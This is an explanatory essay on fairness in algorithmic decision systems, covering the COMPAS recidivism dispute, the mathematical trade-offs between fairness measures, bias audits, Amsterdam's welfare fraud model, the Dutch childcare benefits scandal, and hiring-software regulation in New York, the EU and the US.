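Many companies build a score and leave the decision to the customer. Northpointe (now Equivant), for example, makes COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company supplies the score, and a judge decides whether to release the defendant. Jeffrey's reply defends Northpointe less fully than it seems to.

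Jeffrey's scientist would report only a probability, such as 55 per cent. COMPAS instead gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The "high" label a judge reads therefore depends on a threshold that somebody else chose.

Jeffrey's argument is also strongest when nobody knows how people will use a result. He conceded that in industrial quality control the intended action is often obvious, and a score sold to courts is a similar case. Northpointe may not know what a particular judge will do, but it knows that a high score is unlikely to help a defendant get bail. But courts use such scores for bail, probation and sentencing, where mistakes have different consequences. Jeffrey would be right that one set of labels can't suit all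 three uses, which is a good reason to leave the labels off.

To train a model, developers also have to choose a formula for how bad each error is. Squared error, the usual choice, treats a prediction that is ten points too high as just as bad as one that is ten points too low. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues from choices like this that values aren't confined to the data and the final decision. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some arguments of this type are too hasty, because engineers often have reasons that concern only accuracy. But he agrees that other considerations also influence such choices, and gives the example of a 1989 program for reading handwritten digits. Its designers used squared error rather than a simple count of mistakes because their training method needed a smooth function. That is far from a moral judgement, and Sterkenburg leaves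 open whether this sort of convenience belongs with ethical and social values.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) suggests a better division of responsibility by judging the score separately from the decisions people make with it. A builder can check whether 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk have the outcome, both overall and within each group. The customer has to justify how it treats people with that score. Jeffrey's reply is therefore a good defence for someone who supplies accurate probabilities, without labels, to a customer who can choose a threshold, but not for someone whose probabilities are wrong for one group or whose target was a poor measure.

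### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and searched public records for later arrests, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. They matched people to records by name and date of birth, which gave the wrong match in about 4 per cent of a sample they checked.

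In the main comparison of 7,214 people, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor violations. A medium or high score counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
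| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were wrongly flagged. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 of 1,795 such Black defendants, nearly twice the rate for White defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool missed. It was higher for White defendants, so both kinds of error favoured them.

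Northpointe's answer relied on the last row, positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It was about the same for both races, so a judge could draw roughly the same conclusion from a medium or high score whether the defendant was Black or White. Chouldechova reports that other critics of ProPublica found the scores were also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended about equally often regardless of race.

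Northpointe also objected to the threshold, because counting medium scores as positive raises the false positive rate. ProPublica tried the stricter cut-off and found a proportionally wider gap, with false positive rates of 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for White defendants. This result rules out the possibility that the reporters created the disparity by choosing a convenient threshold.

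ProPublica's other replies were weaker. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression in which Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than White defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. But the COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions and the regression used only a few facts, so the remaining gap could come from answers that ProPublica left out, though that would not settle whether a court should use those answers. The response also states that White defendants with higher scores are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. The table shows that 59 per cent of these White defendants reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of the Black defendants. A higher score did raise the odds of reoffending more for White defendants, but ProPublica mistook this larger increase for a higher likelihood of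 reoffending.

The data also contained an error that both sides missed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had correctly dropped non-reoffenders whom it couldn't follow for two years, but had kept 998 reoffenders it should have dropped for the same reason. Removing them lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
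|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. ProPublica's central finding still holds, because false positive rates depend only on people who weren't rearrested, and the mistake didn't affect them. Northpointe's finding is weaker, because nearly half of the people with medium or high scores weren't rearrested, and the gap in positive predictive value grows from about four points to six. If anything, that gap means the label was slightly too harsh on White defendants.

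The claim that a score means the same thing for everyone is more clearly wrong when women are compared with men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar, treats each side's choice of error measure as a strategy in the argument. That is fair, but each measure also has a real use. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a given score is to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the system is to flag him anyway. ProPublica made much the same point in its first reply to the company, contrasting judges, who are the company's customers, with defendants.

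### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the conflict in Broward County was no accident. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and PPV its positive predictive value. The people the system correctly flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and the people it wrongly flags make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the correct share of all flags, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. That gives

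(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent, and that in both groups PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3. The false positive rates are

1 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 46.7 per cent

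0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7 = 20 per cent

It may be easier to see with people. Take 3,000 from each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 1,050 | 630 |
| Wrongly flagged, so that 60% of flags are correct | 700 | 420 |
| Will not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, so it can have more wrong ones before PPV falls below 60 per cent. It also has fewer people who won't reoffend, so the wrong flags fall on a larger share of them.

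Suppose a better model brought the first group's false positive rate down to 20 per cent without missing any more reoffenders. It would wrongly flag 300 people in that group instead of 700, and 78 per cent of its flags there would be correct, compared with 60 per cent in the other group. The error rates would match, but a flag would no longer indicate the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

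Unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment when a court acts on the scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged as high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who won't reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who were not rearrested received about 2.6 more months on average than white defendants who were not rearrested. The policy is hypothetical, and the result would look quite different if a high score led to extra support, as some American risk scores are meant to do.

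### The same conflict without a threshold

A builder might hope to avoid all this by reporting probabilities and never setting a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
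- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Then

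p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

so p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y), which is also the same in both groups, so the base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, and the system predicts everyone's future perfectly.

Neither exception helps much. Nobody can predict crime or loan defaults perfectly. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can always meet all three conditions, but such a score is useless. A more informative score may meet them too. Asking for the conditions to be met only approximately doesn't help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

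The result has nothing to do with computers. It applies to any way of assigning risk, including a human judge's private estimates.

### What the mathematics leaves open

The proofs show that no system can meet all of these measures at once when base rates differ, but the gap between groups can be large or small. It is therefore a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that fair prediction is impossible or that the disparities in COMPAS were inevitable. In the example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, raising PPV from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the false positive rates to 17.5 and 7.5 per cent. The first rate is still more than twice the second, but the gap shrinks from nearly 27 percentage points to 10, and far fewer people in either group are falsely accused.

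The mathematics also can't show which measure to relax, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation. The case for keeping calibration is that without it, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently for Black and White defendants. The case for equal error rates is that people who won't reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than similar people in another group.

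False positive rates and calibration can both mislead. Suppose Broward County's police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents for trivial offences, and all of them got low scores and none was rearrested. The false positive rate for Black defendants would drop from 44.8 to 28.8 per cent (805 out of 2,795), although COMPAS would still wrongly flag the same 805 people and the police would have treated Black residents worse. Even a careless system can be calibrated. A score that gave every defendant the base rate for their race would be perfectly calibrated by race while ignoring everything else about them.

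The other open question is whether the base rates are fair measurements. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups commit another crime, but the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and some of the second group's apparent false positives are offenders the police didn't catch. Base rates in Broward County may differ because of conduct, policing or both, and nobody can tell from arrest records alone how much each contributes. The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given, so they are no defence for a system whose recorded outcomes are wrong.

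### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Before accepting a trade-off, a team should check that it exists. Many different models can usually predict an outcome about equally well, which researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 borrowers who repay their loans from each of two groups, along with some who don't.

| | Good borrowers refused, group A | Good borrowers refused, group B | Bad borrowers accepted | Total errors |
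|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 160 | 80 | 100 | 340 |
| Model 2 | 125 | 115 | 100 | 340 |

The models are equally accurate, but Model 1 rejects good borrowers in group A twice as often as those in group B, while Model 2 rejects them at nearly the same rate in both groups. A lender that stopped at Model 1 because it worked would not discover that an equally accurate model could treat the groups more equally.

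*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with, though finding the least discriminatory one is hard. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under American law, people who challenge a company's practice for its unequal effects can answer the company's justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the company's goals equally well with less disparity. By the end of 2024, several federal and state regulators had told companies to look for such alternatives while developing their algorithms.

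This kind of search can be fairly simple. The team trains many models with different inputs, settings and random starting points, discards those that perform noticeably worse than the best, and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. It should measure performance by the total harm the errors cause rather than by accuracy, because accuracy treats every error as equally bad. It should then test the chosen model on data not used in the search, because one model out of 500 may look fair by luck.

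The impossibility results still apply to this search. If base rates differ between groups, the chosen model will fail some measure of fairness, and the team has to decide which disparity to reduce before it starts. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, the team will be looking for the model that predicts those wrong outcomes most fairly.

Switching to Model 2 would also deny loans to at least 35 good borrowers in group B whom Model 1 would approve. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes this as predictive multiplicity, meaning that models with the same overall accuracy can give conflicting predictions for the same person. The group B borrowers might reasonably complain, but so might the good borrowers in group A whom Model 1 refused. Keeping Model 1 because it was the first that worked would also have meant choosing between these two sets of borrowers.

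### Choosing a measure and recording it

The most useful question is what happens to the people the system flags. If a flag leads to jail, a refusal or an investigation, the false positive rate deserves the most attention, because false positives harm people for something they weren't going to do. If a flag leads to help, as in the hospital programmes that chose patients by cost, the people with the most to lose are those the system misses, so the team should compare false negative rates. If officials read the score as a probability and weigh it against other facts, calibration matters most. For hiring and admissions, Chouldechova notes that an organisation may want equal selection rates, or the law may require them, but she finds this measure hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

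These are starting points, and a team should calculate the other measures too, because a system can have equal false positive rates across groups and still miss half the sick people in one of them.

Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements, and that those who ignore them will make them anyway, "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". A team setting a threshold can state its judgements in a short paragraph. The lender in the German credit example might write: "We count a bad loan as five times as costly as refusing a good borrower, so we refuse applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 17 per cent. The finance director chose this ratio, which leaves out the borrower's losses. Out of 200 models that performed about equally well, we chose the one with the smallest gap in false positive rates by sex and race. Its scores are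 slightly less well calibrated for women as a result."

A critic could dispute any sentence of that record much more easily than a bare 0.17 in a line of code. The record also helps the lender. If it later finds a way to recover more money from bad loans, its staff will know that the five-to-one ratio is out of date and that they need to recalculate the threshold.

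## Testing a system before and after it is used

A team can choose its target, data and threshold with care and still be wrong about how the finished system will treat people. An audit is a structured test of a system's results for different groups, which either its maker or an outsider can carry out. The steps are much the same for a hiring tool as for a fraud model:

1. Choose the decision to test and the groups to compare. Software that ranks job applicants might affect who gets an interview, who gets the job, or both. The groups should include combinations such as Black women, as the British face recognition test showed.
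2. Calculate how often the system selects people in each group, and how often it makes each kind of mistake.
3. Check whether the groups are large enough to rule out chance.
4. Compare the results with those of the process the system will replace.
5. Repeat the audit on real cases after launch, and again whenever the system or the people it deals with change.

Selection rates are easy to calculate, but error rates require knowing what the right decision was. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can estimate how many would have by approving a small random sample of them, which costs money. A welfare office can investigate a random sample of the applications its software didn't flag. Without such a sample, an auditor can count the people the system wrongly accused but not the cases it missed.

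### The four-fifths rule

American enforcement agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough test of whether a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

If an employer interviews 30 per cent of male applicants and 20 per cent of female applicants, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 20/30, or 0.67. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that auditors flag any ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible adverse impact, the legal term for this kind of disadvantage. A low ratio isn't proof of discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that its test measures ability to do the job.

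The ratio ignores the number of people involved. The standard error of the gap between two selection rates, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be luck. With 100 men and 100 women, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each it is about 2 points, and chance is a very poor explanation.

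| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | What the ratio misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | One more person from group B would make the rates equal |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 27,000 of 100,000 | 0.90 | The gap is almost certainly real and affects 3,000 people |
| 980 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 | 0.98 | Group B is rejected twice as often |

An audit's result also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer interviews 40 white women, 40 Black men, 20 white men and 20 Black women. The employer has interviewed 30 per cent of each race and 30 per cent of each sex, so the ratio of interview rates is 1 for both race and sex. But Black women were half as likely as white women to get an interview.

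The ratio also cannot show whether the employer chose the right people. A tool would pass if it picked the best candidates from one group and random candidates from another. It would also pass if it judged applicants fairly after most women had been put off applying. An auditor therefore needs error rates as well as some knowledge of what happened before the software processed any applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

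Amsterdam followed nearly all of these steps with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. City staff had previously done this first screening. If the model flagged an application, investigators could ask for the applicant's bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their home, but the application wasn't automatically rejected. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, and ran their tests on records that it couldn't legally hand over.

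The city wanted a model that was less biased than its caseworkers and would let it investigate fewer people while finding problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It took many precautions. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding sex, race and other legally protected characteristics. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed so that people can see how each fact affects the score. Residents could read in the Dutch government's public algorithm register that an employee would check the applications the model picked out. The city also took advice from an outside researcher, according to its research site, openresearch.amsterdam.

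The training data were less reassuring because they came from past investigations and could contain the caseworkers' prejudices. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, but staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process.

Leaving out nationality didn't stop the first model from treating Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently.

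| First model's results | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This has a practical advantage, since staff can calculate it by checking only the applications the model flagged. But it differs from the false positive rate in the third row:

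false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The table implies that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 14 per cent of all applicants in each group, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 35 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant could reasonably have said that the burden was uneven. The two measures nearly agree when few people in either group need investigating, so the choice between them matters more on data like these, where about half did.

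### Correcting the bias and trying again

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

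Comparing the model with the old process showed that caseworkers were biased too, but differently. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed to treat non-Dutch applicants slightly better than Dutch ones. So the model wasn't simply copying the caseworkers' overall pattern, and introducing it would have made things worse for immigrants.

The city corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others in training. Suppose the records contain 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of whom were worth investigating, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of whom were. If each of the 400 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 600 as about 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 500 cases worth investigating. Among the remaining applicants, the 600 Western ones count as about 0.83 each and the 400 non-Western ones as 1.25, which again gives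 500 per group. The weighted training data then contain no overall link between nationality and being worth investigating.

Whether reweighting makes the data more accurate depends on why the groups differed. If caseworkers had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, it corrects some of that bias. If those applicants had in fact made more mistakes on their forms, it trains the model on less accurate data to spread the burden more evenly, which may still be a defensible choice.

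On the old applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model already treated full-time parents worse than other people, and that gap widened. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Any such correction can improve one measure of fairness while worsening another.

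### What happened in the pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city let the corrected model screen all incoming applications. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to a story on the Pulitzer Center's site.

The bias then reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations, while the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

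The city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It dates the pilot from April to August, while the journalists date it from June to August, and reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive because the evaluators couldn't determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect.

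The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. The model had replaced caseworkers entirely, so the city could only compare it with their work from an earlier period. Letting caseworkers screen a random tenth of the applications would have allowed a comparison over the same months.

The accounts may disagree less about bias than they appear to. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 500 men and 12.2 per cent of 500 women, so that it wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often. The standard error would be about 2 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap, so the result would be inconclusive. With 5,000 of each, the same gap would be convincing. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether Amsterdam's result was conclusive.

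The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on records in which most people were worth investigating. Such a model will overestimate how many people are worth investigating, and the city's threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias as convincingly. The applicants may have changed, the correction may have been too strong for the new ones, or chance may have played a part. The journalists' figures also have limits, because the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran its analysis.

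On either account, the city had good reason to stop. It had promised a model fairer than its staff, and after the pilot it could not show that it had one. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) ask whether such programs can ever be fair. One short pilot can't settle that question, but it shows that good results on past applications are weak evidence of how a model will perform on new ones.

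### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was careful partly because the national tax authority had not been. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent. Not having Dutch nationality raised a claimant's score. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the system flagged non-Dutch nationals as possible fraudsters more often than Dutch nationals.

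An official had to review each flagged claim by hand, but received no explanation of why it had scored highly and so had little to check. A reviewer who knew that nationality was part of the reason could have objected. Amnesty International concludes that there was no meaningful human oversight.

It also says that the model learned from experience and so reinforced its own bias. Suppose 10 per cent of families in each of two groups of 1,000 make a mistake on their forms. Officials investigate 300 families in the first group and 100 in the second, and find 30 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model that learns from the number of mistakes on record will rate the first group three times as risky, and officials will investigate even more families there. A model that learns from the share of investigations that found a mistake would rate both groups the same, at 10 per cent.

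The rules for recovering money caused much of the harm. The authority could demand a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature or a parental contribution that the family had only partly paid. Under such a rule, a family that received €12,000 and couldn't account for €600 would owe the full €12,000. Families fell into debt, and some lost their jobs or homes. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called what happened an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

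Software wasn't the only cause, because fraud teams also pursued all the customers of particular childminding agencies together. A fairness audit of the risk score would have found only part of the problem. It could have revealed the use of nationality, which anyone reading the list of inputs would also have noticed. Even a score that flagged every nationality equally would have sent families into a process that could ruin them over a missing signature. An auditor should therefore ask what happens after a flag and how easily a person can get a wrong one reversed.

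### Adverts that reach different people

Online advertising supplies a well-documented example of bias that appears only in use, much like the emergent bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum described.

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through Optimization*, a study of how Facebook delivered adverts. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but the company's software selects which members of it see the advert. The researchers bought adverts for several kinds of job, gave them all the same target audience, and recorded who saw them. Facebook reported viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records that listed race to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicated whether the viewer was Black or white.

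The advertiser had not asked for an audience of any particular gender or race, but in the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the timber industry reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

Facebook's software apparently predicted from an advert's image who would be interested, before anyone had a chance to react. To check whether it was instead responding to women scrolling past the timber adverts, the researchers made the images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but a computer could still read the picture. The skew remained. Competition also played a part, because reaching women often costs more, so an advert with a small budget tends to go to more men.

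The researchers couldn't inspect Facebook's software, and they measured who saw the adverts, not who applied or got a job. Still, an employer who audited its applicants with the four-fifths rule would have missed the problem, because the women who never saw the timber advert wouldn't appear in its records.

These experiments are now old, and Facebook's owner, Meta, later agreed with the US government to change how it delivers housing adverts. But in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Dutch users.

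### Comparing software with judges

An auditor who tests only the software will find faults in almost any system, and may conclude that people should make the decision instead. The best-known evidence against that conclusion is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court.

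The researchers trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to return to court, then simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, failures to return fell by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to return. The judges had released many defendants whom the model rated as very risky, while jailing others whom it rated as much safer.

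The simulated gains didn't require more racial disparity. The researchers could adjust the model's decisions to reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed, and it still did much better than the judges. In this case, a model could have been both fairer and more accurate than the judges were.

Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them, which makes any such study difficult. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The model can start with the lenient judge's 90 and choose ten more to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on record, and the researchers can compare them directly with those of the strict judge's 80. The model's choices did better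 in this test as well.

But that method can only simulate jailing more people. To simulate releasing someone whom a judge jailed, the researchers had to assume that he would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have jailed him because of something that isn't in the records, such as a threat he made in court. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this and found that the effect of such unrecorded information would have to be implausibly large to cancel the gains.

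The simulation also assumed that the court would follow the model. Real judges might ignore it when it recommends release and follow it when it recommends jail, which would put more people in jail. They may also care about things the model wasn't trained to predict, such as whether a defendant has children at home. Like Smart Check, the model looked good on old cases, which is a strong reason to try it but a weaker reason to expect gains of that size.

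### New York's compulsory audits

Few organisations test their systems as thoroughly as Amsterdam did. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. One answer is to make audits compulsory.

New York City began requiring bias audits of hiring software in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias, publish the results, including impact ratios, and tell applicants about the tool in the job listing. The law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a bad impact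 ratio.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers to see whether they complied. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The rules cover a tool only if it largely decides the outcome, for instance by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. A company whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that uses no software or one that is ignoring the law.

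Employers also have an incentive not to publish their audits. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The published audits therefore probably come from employers with better results than average, so they are not a reliable guide to how biased hiring software is in general.

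Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly. According to AI Audits USA, the city found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

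The law has shown that requiring an audit achieves little if companies can decide for themselves whether they need one. A simple improvement would be to make every large employer state publicly whether it uses such software and explain any exemption it claims. Inspectors could then check the claims.

### European rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

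These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including in hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the regulation, the delay was due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had so far published one of the standards, on quality management.

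A system on the market before the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules therefore wouldn't apply to a hiring tool that a company started selling in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to test whether a system treats people differently because of these characteristics. Article 4a of the new regulation already helps auditors by letting the makers and users of AI systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also keep the sensitive data secure, give no other party access,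 and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The article expressly creates no duty to test systems outside the high-risk category. The ban on access by others could also hinder independent auditors, who may have to do what the journalists did in Amsterdam and design tests for the organisation to run on its own records.

As of December 2026, the AI Act permits using sensitive data to test for bias, but its main duties to test are not yet enforced. Discrimination and data protection laws still protect Europeans, because they apply to decisions made with software just as they do to other decisions.

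### American law and the Workday case

In the United States, most of the pressure to test comes from discrimination law. Federal law on age discrimination, for example, lets people challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages older applicants even if nobody intended it to. They must show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order didn't stop private citizens from suing.

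Some states have added their own rules. Mills reports that a Connecticut law, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't escape liability by saying that the software made the choice.

The most important case so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against the company that makes the hiring software rather than the employers who use it. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging that its recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Proskauer's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, he argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let the case go ahead.

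One of the disputed tools compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this wasn't a recommendation. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument at this stage in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) and allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She decided only whether the allegations were plausible and similar enough to consider together, not whether the software is biased.

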